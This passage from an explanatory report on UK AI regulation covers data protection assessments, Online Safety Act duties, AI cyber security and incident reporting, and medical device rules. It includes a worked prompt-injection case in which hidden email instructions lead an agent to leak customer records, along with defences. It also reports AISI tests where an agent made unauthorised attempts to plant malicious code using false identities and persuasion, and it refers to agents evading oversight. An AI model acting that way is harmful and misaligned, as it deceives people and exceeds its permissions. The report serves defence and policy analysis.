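Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the ICO to prepare the code, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making*. Several law firms expected the code during 2026, but the ICO still called it forthcoming in mid-November. Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) notes that it will apply to organisations that use AI as well as to developers. The ICO will take the code into account when it enforces the law, so a DPIA written now should include a date for checking it against the final text.

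The work on agents is at an earlier stage. In its 37-page call for evidence, which opened on 8 October, the ICO sets out how it currently interprets the law and asks companies how they deal with it. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 requests under six themes. Eight concern transparency, including summaries that show what an agent did and whose data it used. Others cover keeping users' data separate and keeping logs that identify the agent and reveal tampering.

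Companies are not required to answer these questions, but one that gives an agent access to personal data would be wise to do so. It can already control which records the agent may open and which actions it may take, and it should be able to reconstruct afterwards what the agent opened and did. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, has said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO has also asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI about recent tests and deployments, after reports that some agents had bypassed protections and accessed external systems.

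### Signs of a bad DPIA

A company that writes its DPIA after launch has already broken the law, but writing one before launch is only weak evidence that the assessment influenced the company's decisions. Snap wrote its first version three days before launching its chatbot. Stronger evidence is anything the company dropped, delayed or redesigned because of the assessment. If the company changed nothing, it probably wrote the DPIA to fit a decision it had already made.

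Some deployers copy the supplier's document. It may describe the model accurately, but the supplier doesn't know who will use the product. For example, OpenAI could not have told Snap that about 14.5 per cent of Snapchat's daily UK users were aged 13 to 17. If another company could use the DPIA by changing only the name on it, the deployer has not yet done its own assessment.

A lack of numbers is another bad sign. Snap's fourth version omitted the number of people using My AI and referred readers to the company's data science team instead. A "low" rating means little unless readers know how many people the system affects, how many trials staff ran and how many went wrong.

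The last sign is that no specific person is responsible for the document. Snap's staff recorded a high risk to teenagers as "accepted" in four consecutive versions, and the company said no one on the team noticed. A director who had to sign off that entry would probably have asked what it meant.

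## Assessing chatbots and generated content under the Online Safety Act

Snap's DPIA for My AI covered what the company did with users' messages. The Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces, covers the risk that a chatbot produces something illegal or that people use it to commit a crime. The Act requires many online services to assess that risk in writing. It does not apply to some chatbots, including some of those that people confide in most.

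### Which AI services the Act covers

Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) lists three kinds of service under the Act:

- user-to-user services, where people can come across content that other users have made or shared;
- search services, which search more than one website or database;
- services that publish pornographic images, video or audio.

The Act applies to a chatbot that is, or is part of, a user-to-user service, a search service or a service that publishes pornography. User-to-user and search services must carry out risk assessments. Pornography publishers have a narrower duty to keep children out with "highly effective" age checks. This duty excludes pornography that is only text, so it does not cover a companion chatbot whose sexual content consists only of written messages.

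If a user posts an AI-generated picture on a social network, the network has the same duties as it would for a photograph. But a chatbot is outside the Act if it talks to one person at a time, answers without searching several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. As a result, if two companies offered the same model to the same teenagers, and only one added a web search, only that company would have to assess the risk of the model encouraging suicide. The gap affects many families, since Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that children use chatbots more than adults do, and that both turn to them for companionship.

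The law is also unclear about chatbots inside services that the Act does cover. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* questions whether the output of a provider's own chatbot is "regulated content", because no user wrote it. A provider would still be unwise to leave its chatbot out of the assessment, because Ofcom says the rules cover chatbots that are part of a regulated service.

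### Ofcom's four steps

The Act requires a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of illegal content, and existing services had to complete their first by 16 March 2025. Ofcom's guidance sets out a four-step method. Providers may use another method, but they must show that it meets the legal standard.

The provider first works out which kinds of illegal content to assess. Ofcom's original guidance listed 17 kinds of "priority" content, including terrorism, fraud, child sexual abuse and intimate image abuse, and Parliament has since added offences. The provider compares its service with Ofcom's risk profiles, which link features such as anonymous accounts or image posting to particular crimes.

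In the second step, the provider rates each kind of content as a high, medium, low or negligible risk, based on how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Every provider should use core evidence, including complaints, past incidents and what it knows about its users' ages. Ofcom expects large services, and those with several risk factors, to add stronger evidence such as product tests, outside experts' views or independent audits. For a generative AI service, product tests matter most because a new feature has no history of complaints.

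The provider then chooses and implements safeguards. Ofcom's codes of practice recommend measures for each type of service, and a provider that follows them is treated as complying with the corresponding duties. It may use other measures if it records how they meet the Act. In a letter to providers about generative AI, Ofcom highlighted having a named person accountable for compliance and a content moderation function. A provider's risk ratings affect how much it has to do, because the codes recommend extra measures for services with a medium or high risk of two or more kinds of illegal content. This gives providers a reason to rate risks as low, so an assessor should check the low ratings most closely.

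The last step is to report the results to senior managers and keep the assessment up to date. Ofcom recommends a review at least once a year. The Act requires a written record that is easy to understand, and a further assessment before any significant change to the service's design or operation.

### What the children's assessment adds

The provider of a user-to-user or search service must also establish whether children are likely to use it. It can conclude that children cannot access the service only if it has highly effective age checks, and a tick-box declaration that the user is over 18 does not qualify. If they can, the provider must consider whether a significant number of children use the service, or whether it is likely to attract them.

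A service that children are likely to use needs a second assessment, which covers content that is legal but harmful to them. The most serious kinds are pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Others include bullying and violent content. The provider follows the same four steps but must also consider each age group of children separately and assess features that let adults find or contact children. Existing services had to finish this assessment by 24 July 2025.

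### Fines and court orders

Ofcom can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A company with qualifying revenue of £20 million could therefore be fined £18 million. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it.

These powers are weaker against small companies abroad. Ofcom's online safety director, Oliver Griffiths, told a Lords committee that fines are particularly hard to collect from overseas sites with no UK assets (*Online Safety Act*, 2026). Ofcom cannot get a court order just because a company has not paid, and it can start the court process only while the site is still breaking the rules.

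### The investigation of X over Grok

Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X on 12 January 2026, after widespread reports that people were using the Grok chatbot there to create and share undressed images of real people and sexualised images of children. According to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026), part of the investigation concerns whether X carried out an updated risk assessment before making significant changes to its service. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* interprets these changes as the introduction or modification of Grok.

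Launching a tool that alters photographs of real people on a network where anyone can share the results is surely a significant change. An assessor would want to see a document, dated before the launch, on how people would use the tool. Ofcom has not said publicly whether X had one.

IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reported X's response that Grok would stop "undressing" images of real people where this is illegal. Ofcom welcomed this but kept the case open, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. The restriction may well prevent further harm, but it does not affect whether X assessed the risk in time.

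The case was still open at Ofcom's last update, on 14 October. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that staff had found a separate fault, which in certain circumstances left pornography visible to account holders who had not proved their age. X fixed it immediately. Ofcom then narrowed the investigation to illegal content and set aside the duties to protect children without making findings on them. Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, in which it would set out any breach and invite X to reply. It planned another update before the end of the year.

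The investigation does not cover Grok's own app and website. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, notes that Ofcom decided in early February not to investigate xAI, which provides the standalone version, because the Act does not regulate all chatbots. The separate data protection investigation of Grok does not depend on which chatbots the Act regulates.

Ofcom's other cases on AI services have mostly concerned age checks. It is investigating Novi, which runs a companion chatbot with between 100,000 and 300,000 UK users, according to GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety*. In November 2025 it fined Itai Tech, the company behind the "nudification" site Undress.cc, £50,000 for failing to use age checks and a further £5,000 for not answering a request for information. Age checks do not protect the adults whose pictures users upload to such a site. The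 Crime and Policing Act 2026 protects them more directly by making it an offence to supply a tool for creating fake intimate images.

### The power to cover more chatbots

The same Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to other generative AI services by regulations. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), ministers may use this power to reduce the risk from illegal AI-generated content, or from people using AI services to commit priority offences. They can impose duties similar to the existing ones, exempt some types of service, set thresholds and include foreign services with links to the UK. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations.

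Critics object to how much this leaves to ministers. Lorna Woods, a law professor who advises the Online Safety Act Network, described it in Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* as "basically [introducing] a third of the Online Safety Act". The government argues that the technology changes too fast to wait for another bill. That is a fair reason for a flexible power, but MPs and peers can normally only accept or reject such regulations, not amend them.

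Ministers have not yet made any regulations, so they still owe Parliament a progress report by 31 December. DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) says that they opened a consultation on 8 December 2026, which closes on 26 January 2027, and plan to put regulations before Parliament later in 2027. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reported that the government is asking how, rather than whether, to close the gap, and proposes a new category of AI services under Ofcom.

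The proposals would cover chatbots that neither search the live internet nor let users share content, as well as image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) also lists some companion chatbots and code generators, and mentions "targeted exemptions". The appliance shop's assistant could fall within these categories unless the final rules exempt customer service tools.

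The power is limited to illegal content and crime. If these regulations bring a one-to-one chatbot under the Act, its provider would have to assess whether the chatbot encourages suicide, because encouraging suicide is a crime. The regulations could not require the provider to assess legal material that is harmful to children. The News International reports that the government plans separate restrictions on sexual conversations between chatbots and under-18s.

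### A companion chatbot adds pictures and a gallery

Suppose a companion app has 400,000 monthly users in the UK. Its chatbot only writes text, answers from its own model and keeps every conversation private, so the Act does not apply. The company now wants to add image generation, including from photos users upload, and a public gallery where users can post the results and comment on them.

The picture tool alone would bring the app under the Act only if it could produce pornography, in which case the company would need age checks. The gallery makes the app a user-to-user service, whatever the pictures show. A service that newly comes under the Act has three months to complete its first illegal content assessment, so the company could open the gallery before finishing the assessment. It would do better to finish first, while it can still easily decide not to accept photos of real people.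 Once the app is under the Act, the company must assess every significant change before making it.

The table shows how the ratings might change. The ratings for the text-only app are the company's own estimates, since the law did not require ratings for it.

| Kind of illegal content | Text only | Pictures and gallery | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate image abuse | Negligible | High | Users can upload a photo of anyone and show the result to strangers |
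| Child sexual abuse images | Negligible | High | The same tool could alter a photo of a child |
| Fraud | Low | Medium | Strangers can reach users through comments |
| Encouraging suicide | Medium | Medium | The main risk is in private conversations, which stay the same |

To test the first rating, staff make 1,000 attempts to undress adults in photos, using pictures of consenting colleagues. The tool produces the image 30 times. If users make 10,000 such attempts a month, about 300 will succeed, or anywhere from about 200 to 430 given the size of the test. If users then try to post 100 of those images in the gallery and a filter blocks 90, the company might be tempted to record ten images a month and call the risk medium.

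That would be a mistake, because the other 290 images also exist. According to Osborne Clarke, the Crime and Policing Act makes creating fake intimate images of an adult a priority offence, and a user-to-user service must assess the risk that people will use it to commit priority offences. The rating should stay high until the company changes the tool itself. Software that recognises copies of known abusive images would not help much, because a newly generated image has no earlier copy to match.

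The company cannot test the second rating in the same way. Making a child abuse image is a crime even when done to test a safeguard, so staff without legal authorisation have to rely on related tests, such as whether the tool refuses any photo of a child, and on advice from specialist organisations.

The app's terms require users to be at least 18, but it checks age only with a tick-box. The company therefore has to assume that children can access it, and a companion chatbot may well attract them. Unless the company introduces proper age checks, it will probably need the children's assessment too. It also has to revise its DPIA, because the uploaded photos may show people who never signed up.

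An entry in the record might read:

> The risk of intimate image abuse is high. In tests on 2–6 March, the tool undressed an adult in 30 of 1,000 attempts. The gallery filter stopped 90 per cent of the images that testers tried to post, but it did not prevent their creation. On 12 March, the head of product rejected launching with the filter alone and decided to remove photo uploads, repeat the tests with written descriptions of real people, and delay the launch until the results are in. The next review is due before any change to the image model, or when the new AI regulations appear.

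The company should also check the current codes. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* notes that Ofcom announced new measures for detecting intimate image abuse in May 2026. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put such measures in place. DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) states that further draft changes went to ministers on 16 November.

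### Whether the assessments make anyone safer

People often complain that companies under this kind of regulation write the documents and carry on as before, and there is some evidence for this. *The Online Safety Act* (Communications and Digital Committee, 2026) records a hearing on 3 November 2026 at which the chair cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties began. Nine months is a short time, and the finding covers the whole regime, so it cannot show whether the assessments in particular failed. But if thousands of providers had found serious risks and acted on them, some improvement should have been visible.

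Ofcom's checks on individual assessments have had mixed results. Snapchat reworked its risk assessment under pressure from Ofcom, GRC Report says, much as Snap had rewritten its DPIA for the ICO. The message board 4chan did not hand over its assessment, and Ofcom fined it £20,000 in October 2025. According to Reed Smith, Ofcom issued a provisional notice about the image-sharing site Im.ge's risk assessment duties in February 2026, withdrew it after receiving representations, and issued a revised one on 30 July. More than five months after the first notice, Ofcom had not reached a final decision.

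In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, the lawyer Graham Smith (2026) argues that the slow pace was predictable, because Parliament gave Ofcom dozens of documents to write and consult on. Supporters of the Act put more of the blame on Ofcom, which they consider too cautious.

The written assessment requirement lets Ofcom act against a provider that launched a risky feature without assessing it, without first proving that particular images were illegal. This helps only if Ofcom asks for the assessment and reads it critically. X fixed its age checks after Ofcom's staff found the fault, although its children's assessment had been due more than five months before the investigation began.

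## Assessing security risks and reporting incidents

Providers under the Online Safety Act assess what their users might see or do. An organisation that lets an AI system read its email or query its databases also has to consider what an attacker could make the system do, and what the system might do without any attacker. The government's detailed advice on this is voluntary. A bill in its final stages in Parliament would impose binding duties on essential services and their suppliers, and ministers want it to give them powers over AI developers too.

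### The cyber security code and the European standard

DSIT published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. Its 13 principles cover an AI system's life from design to disposal. Each principle has more detailed provisions, worded as "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The requirements apply only to organisations that choose to follow the code.

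The code divides the work between three main roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators (roughly the deployers) run it, and data custodians control who may use the data and keep it accurate. One company may have all three roles, and a deployer that adapts a model it has bought also takes on the developer's role. The right-hand column below contains suggestions for an assessor and is not part of the code.

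| Principle | Mainly for | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Raise awareness of threats | All three roles | Staff training that covers attacks on AI |
| 2. Design for security as well as performance | Developers, operators | A reason for each permission the system has |
| 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, operators | A dated list of threats, with decisions |
| 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, operators | The name of someone who can overrule the system |
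| 5. Identify, track and protect assets | All three roles | An inventory that includes models and prompts |
| 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, operators | Access controls and a rehearsed incident plan |
| 7. Secure the supply chain | All three roles | Checks on bought models and add-ons |
| 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers | A history of changes |
| 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, operators | Security tests from before the launch |
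| 10. Communicate with users and affected people | Operators, with developers' help | What users would hear after an incident |
| 11. Keep up with updates and patches | Developers, operators | New tests after each major update |
| 12. Monitor behaviour | Developers, operators | Logs, and the name of whoever reads them |
| 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Developers, operators | Proof of deletion |

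ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and later into a full European standard, EN 304 223. The standard has the same 13 principles and is also voluntary. A customer can make it binding on a supplier by writing it into their contract, which is probably its most practical use. But neither the code nor the standard specifies how many failed tests are too many, so two companies could follow the standard and end up with very different levels of security.

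### Securing an agent that reads email

Suppose an IT support firm has 120 staff and 60 business customers, including two hospital trusts. It wants an AI agent to read incoming requests, look up the customer's systems in a database and send a reply.

The firm's staff start by listing what the agent can reach and what it can do there. The agent can read and send email and search a database that holds the network layouts and administrators' names for all 60 customers. The list should also include the agent's passwords, instructions and logs. Staff often find permissions that nobody asked for. For example, the standard database connection may let the agent change records when it only needs to read them.

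Next come the threats. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) names several that are particular to agents:

- prompt injection, in which someone hides hostile instructions in text the agent will read;
- excessive agency, which means giving the agent more freedom than its task needs;
- privilege escalation through chains of tools, where steps that are harmless separately add up to access nobody intended;
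- evasion of human oversight.

Prompt injection is the main concern here because anyone can email the firm. The model receives the firm's instructions and a stranger's attachment in the same text input and has no fully reliable way to determine which to follow.

The firm tests this by sending the agent 500 emails with planted instructions to forward confidential records. The agent follows the instructions in five of them, or 1 per cent. If each email is an independent attempt, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A filter that cut the rate to 0.2 per cent would still leave an 18 per cent chance.

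Limiting the agent's permissions works better. The agent reads text from strangers, sees confidential data and can send messages out, a combination that the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three makes it much harder for an attacker to extract data with a hidden instruction. The firm has to read its customers' email, but it can limit each search to the records of the customer who made the request and hold messages to unfamiliar addresses until staff approve them. It should confirm the customer's identity through a login, because attackers can forge a sender's address.

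When staff repeat the 500 tests, the agent may well obey the same five emails, but under the new limits it can reach only one customer's records instead of 60, and cannot send them to a stranger without approval. An assessor who looked only at the success rate would miss this improvement.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave similar advice on 20 August 2026, urging organisations to limit agents' access, monitor their actions and keep the ability to shut them down, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). CIR Magazine's *NCSC* adds that organisations should assess how much autonomy a system needs and be able to trace each action to a particular system or user. The NCSC and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the US have also issued guidance on adopting agents, in which they point out that organisations already face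 many of the risks, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*.

To make the agent's actions traceable, the support firm should give it its own account instead of an employee's. The firm should log the email the agent was reading, each search it made, each message it sent and who approved that message, and should store the log where the agent cannot alter it. Since the log will contain customers' details, the firm's DPIA has to cover it.

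The firm also needs to work out how quickly it could stop the agent. If the agent can send 40 emails a minute and staff take 15 minutes to notice a problem and act, it could send 600 emails before they stop it. A limit of 20 an hour would reduce that to about five. Closing the program may not be enough, because tasks already in the queue can still run. Staff should therefore also cancel the agent's passwords and access keys. They should rehearse and time this process, and check that people can handle the mailbox while the agent is off.

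### Agents that left their tests in 2026

AISI's cyber tests in July 2026 showed that an agent can take unauthorised actions without any hidden instruction from an attacker. In the most serious of the 19 such actions, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. It researched the project's maintainers, created false online identities and tried to persuade a maintainer to approve the code. AISI identified no real-world harm from the incidents.

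AISI published its report a week after the last of these runs, and Anthropic later published its own assessment. OpenAI has also disclosed the separate case in which its unreleased model reached outside systems.

No general UK rule requires AI developers to tell the public about security incidents. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services and some digital companies to report serious incidents, but only those that affect their own services. An AI developer that counted as a cloud provider would therefore not have to report that its agent had attacked somebody else. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access a computer knowing that the access is unauthorised, but does not require anyone to report themselves.

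Data protection law comes closest to requiring reports of AI incidents. If an agent opens personal data on another organisation's system, that organisation may have to report a breach to the ICO. It can report the breach only if it finds out, and the people running the test are the most likely to know. The known incidents are those that AISI and the companies chose to publish, and there may have been others.

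### What the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update the 2018 regulations. These already cover energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, along with some digital services, as Westminster Brief records. Ministers introduced the Bill on 12 November 2025. In that version it would add:

- data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if the owner uses the centre only for itself;
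- companies that remotely control large amounts of electrical equipment, such as networks of car chargers;
- medium and large managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT;
- suppliers that a regulator designates as critical.

An attacker who breaks into a managed service provider may reach all its customers. MPs discussed this risk in a committee debate on 5 February, and one mentioned the damage that Jaguar Land Rover's problems had done in the west midlands, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026). The Bill would not cover car makers as such. It also leaves out the food sector, and Narayan had to write to MPs in July to explain why.

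The Bill would require the organisations it covers to take appropriate and proportionate measures to manage the risks to their systems. They wouldn't have to follow the AI code, but an operator that connects an agent to an essential service would need to show that it had considered the same threats. People to do this work may be hard to find, since several witnesses told the committee that Britain lacks skilled cyber security professionals.

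Organisations would have to report incidents sooner and report more kinds of incident. They would have to send a first notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The NCSC would receive both. Organisations would also have to report significant incidents that compromised their systems without interrupting the service. This change is important for AI agents because an agent could copy a database without interrupting the service.

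In September, the government widened the test for reporting again by extending the data that providers must consider (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). The bill as introduced set a maximum fine of £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, for failing to comply with the main duties.

The Bill was not yet law on 28 November 2026. The Commons had considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December. The two Houses must agree on the text before the Bill can receive royal assent. Even then, many of the duties will apply only once ministers have made regulations and brought them into force, so an assessor should check the start date of each duty.

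### The reporting clock for one incident

Suppose the support firm launches its agent without the limits described above, after the Bill's reporting duties have come into force. At 16:00 on a Friday, the agent opens a document with hidden instructions. It emails a stranger the network layouts and administrators' names of 14 customers, including both hospital trusts. Monitoring software sends an alert at 17:10, but the office is closing and nobody reads it until 09:30 on Saturday, when an engineer checks the log and confirms what happened.

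| Time | What the firm has to do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 09:30 | Stop the agent, save the logs and start the clock | Good practice |
| As soon as possible on Saturday | Tell customers whose personal data the firm was handling for them | Binding now |
| Sunday, 09:30 | Send the first notification to the ICO, with a copy to the NCSC | Proposed: 24 hours |
| Tuesday, 09:30 | Send the full report | Proposed: 72 hours |
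| Tuesday, 09:30 | Report the breach of any personal data the firm controls itself, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Binding now |
| After the full report | Identify the customers likely to suffer harm, tell them and keep them informed | Proposed |

Weekend hours count towards the notification period. The firm might also face a dispute about when that period began. If the ICO decided that the firm became aware of the incident when the alert arrived, the first notification would be due at 17:10 on Saturday, less than eight hours after the engineer read the alert. The firm can avoid this dispute by having someone on call to read serious alerts.

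The first notification can be short. It identifies the firm, the affected service and the incident. The later report adds what the firm knows about the causes and consequences. A firm that waits until it fully understands the incident will probably miss the first deadline.

Another problem is that the Bill would not require the firm to tell customers until after it had submitted the full report, so the firm could meet every deadline and still leave the hospitals uninformed until Tuesday. By then, an attacker would have had their network layouts for more than three days. Data protection law requires the firm to tell the hospitals sooner about breaches of personal data it handles for them, and a careful hospital would put a deadline of a few hours in the contract to cover everything else.

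### The AI amendment of October 2026

For most of its passage, the Bill contained little about AI. Senior lawmakers warned that it did not deal with AI effectively, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*. On 12 October the government promised to consider stronger protection for essential services, including protection against "loss of control", which Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. Ministers tabled an amendment one week later.

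Its stated purpose is to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents occur and stop them from happening again, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The support firm's incident would qualify, because an attacker used hidden instructions to extract data. Ministers who spoke of loss of control had in mind cases like an agent causing the same leak without an attacker. Whether both count as AI incidents will depend on the final definition Parliament approves.

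As well as collecting reports, the government could carry out its own inspections and tests, require developers to test their models, and impose sanctions on those that refuse, according to Smith. A developer could come under the Bill without a direct contract with the government. For example, a regulator could treat it as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. Smith says this could also apply to the developer of an open-weight model that somebody else had built on.

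Regulations and a consultation with industry are still to come, so companies cannot yet plan for every detail. A developer with British customers in energy, health or water could find out now which of those customers depend on its models. Deployers could check whether their contracts would let the developer hand over the logs an investigator would want.

The amendment is separate from the power to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security, which ministers were considering in September. It is also narrower than a duty to test every frontier model before release, because it depends on a connection to the services that the Bill protects. It may not be much narrower, though, if most essential services come to use the same few models.

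### Criticism of the clause

Smith first objects that the clause is too broad. Ministers would have wide discretion over which companies to inspect and what tests to demand, so developers could find both hard to predict. The later regulations may reduce this uncertainty, but they will also leave important decisions to the ministers who will use the powers.

The second complaint is that foreign developers may decide the British market is too much trouble. Smith argues that Britain has a lot to lose if they do, because it has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the US. The comparison suggests that heavier regulation may cause more delay, but it doesn't show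 how much this clause would add, and the UK reached 7 per cent without an AI law.

This dependence on foreign models is also the best reason to extend the power to developers abroad. If almost all the models used in British hospitals and electricity companies come from overseas, a power limited to British developers would cover almost none of them. Enforcement would still be harder against a company with no staff or assets in the UK, as Ofcom has found with small foreign websites.

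The complaint about scrutiny is the best supported. The Commons completed its main stages on 16 June, and the Lords committees on the constitution and on delegated powers reported in July, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). Ministers tabled the clause months later. Smith expected 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. That was slightly too pessimistic, because the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, but debates at that stage are usually short and cover many changes at once.

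Narayan set out ministers' general case for action the week before the clause appeared, telling Parliament that the country "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of their own technology. The government would consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out. This is a good argument for some power to investigate, but a weaker response to concerns about scrutiny. Seven days left little time to consult anyone about the wording, and the promised consultation will come after Parliament has decided whether to grant the power.

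### Collecting near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The government said on 12 October that it would look at how organisations could identify and report near misses involving AI, so that others can learn from them. The details of this plan are not yet settled.

Ben Spencer, the Conservative shadow minister, had made a similar proposal in February. His amendment covered new kinds of failure in machine-learning systems, including failures whose effects someone had "mitigated or prevented" (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). When asked about such failures in March, Narayan said the Bill would make providers report "more forms of harmful cyber incident". A duty to report harmful incidents is likely to leave out most near misses, because they have not harmed anyone.

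The Bill's definition of an incident goes further. It includes events that are merely capable of having an adverse effect and, for data centres, incidents that "could have had" a significant impact. Baroness Neville-Jones tabled amendments in the Lords to narrow both, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The wider wording would cover more warning signs but make it harder for a company to know when the 24 hours begin.

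The support firm example shows why near misses are worth collecting. Suppose the firm's agent drafts a reply containing another customer's network layout, and a member of staff notices and deletes it. No data has left the firm, so it probably doesn't have to report the error. But a second firm may use the same agent without a human check, and a report from the first firm could prevent a leak there.

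Too many reports would defeat the purpose of reporting. If 1,000 firms each reported 30 blocked messages a month, officials would have 30,000 to read, most of them trivial. It might be better to require reports only of events in which luck or the last remaining safeguard was all that prevented serious harm.

Companies will also hesitate to report mistakes they could be fined for. British aviation has had a confidential reporting scheme since 1982, separate from the regulator, so that pilots and engineers can describe errors without giving their names to the body that licenses them. An AI scheme would need similar protection, which would be difficult to arrange if reports could trigger an investigation under the new clause.

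## Safety approval in health care, driverless vehicles and finance

Incident reports help only after a failure or near miss. Some sectors also have a check before a system is used, but who does it varies widely. A company will need the government's permission to put a self-driving car on the market. Software that diagnoses disease needs a certificate from an outside body, but software that writes up a doctor's notes does not. A bank can use AI to help decide who gets a loan once its own staff have approved the system.

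### When software counts as a medical device

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The instructions, labels and advertising show what the maker intends.

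MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) applies the test to AI that listens to a consultation and writes it up. This guidance, published on 29 July, gives nine examples, including these six:

| What the product does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Summarises a consultation for the clinician to check | No |
| Suggests clinical codes for conditions that someone named aloud | No |
| Drafts a discharge letter from the patient's record | No |
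| Only summarises, but the maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis" | Yes |
| Offers optional "insights" with possible diagnoses | Yes |
| Saves the note and orders tests without a clinician's approval | Yes |

The first and fourth products could run on identical code. A maker can't avoid the rules with a disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" if its sales material implies the opposite. An update that adds a medical function can also turn an ordinary product into a medical device.

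Language models complicate this distinction because they sometimes offer unrequested diagnoses. The MHRA does not treat an unintended output as a new purpose, but it expects makers to design their products to stay within the stated purpose and to rely on warnings only after applying better safeguards.

### What the medicines regulator requires

The maker of a device must classify it from Class I (lowest risk) to Class III, compile technical and clinical evidence that it is safe and performs as claimed, and register it with the MHRA. For Class I, the maker declares for itself that it has met the rules. From Class IIa upwards, an approved body, an independent organisation that the MHRA designates, must certify the device before it goes on sale. Under the MHRA guidance, software that estimates the probability of a disease belongs in Class IIa if clinicians will rely on that figure to choose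 a treatment. Most other software falls into Class I by default.

The MHRA itself therefore examines few AI products before they reach patients. Its work comes mainly afterwards, when makers must monitor their devices and report serious incidents. These include events that "might have led" to death or a serious decline in health, according to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*. Unlike most AI developers, device makers already have a duty to report near misses.

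The AI Airlock is the MHRA's trial scheme for products that fit these rules badly. Manufacturers work with the regulator to test what evidence would show that such a product is safe, but taking part does not count as approval. The pilot began in 2024 with five products and explored how to detect when a language model makes things up, how much explanation clinicians need, and how to notice when a product gets worse in use. Phase 3, which opened for applications on 6 October 2026, covers monitoring devices after release, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

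One participant in the pilot, Newton's Tree, monitors AI systems in NHS hospitals. Its chief executive, Haris Shuaib, has said that a system's performance can change once it is in routine use. He has an interest in saying so because his company sells monitoring, but the claim is plausible. After a system is certified, a hospital may replace its scanners or start treating a different mix of patients, and the certificate does not cover the new conditions.

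### The two NHS clinical safety standards

Health IT in England also has to meet two clinical safety standards, whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their products. Each requires a clinical safety officer, a hazard log and a safety case (the same kind of argument that frontier AI developers are starting to write). The officer must be a registered clinician with training in risk management.

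The two standards overlap on purpose. A manufacturer can show that its software rarely loses data, but a clinic has to assess the local hazards that the manufacturer does not know about, such as wifi that drops out every afternoon or locum doctors who share a login.

The current versions of the clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018, before doctors could use language models to write their notes. In NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, 11 focus groups of manufacturers, care providers and safety officers identified AI governance as a critical gap and found current compliance checks insufficient. The review has not yet produced new versions of the standards.

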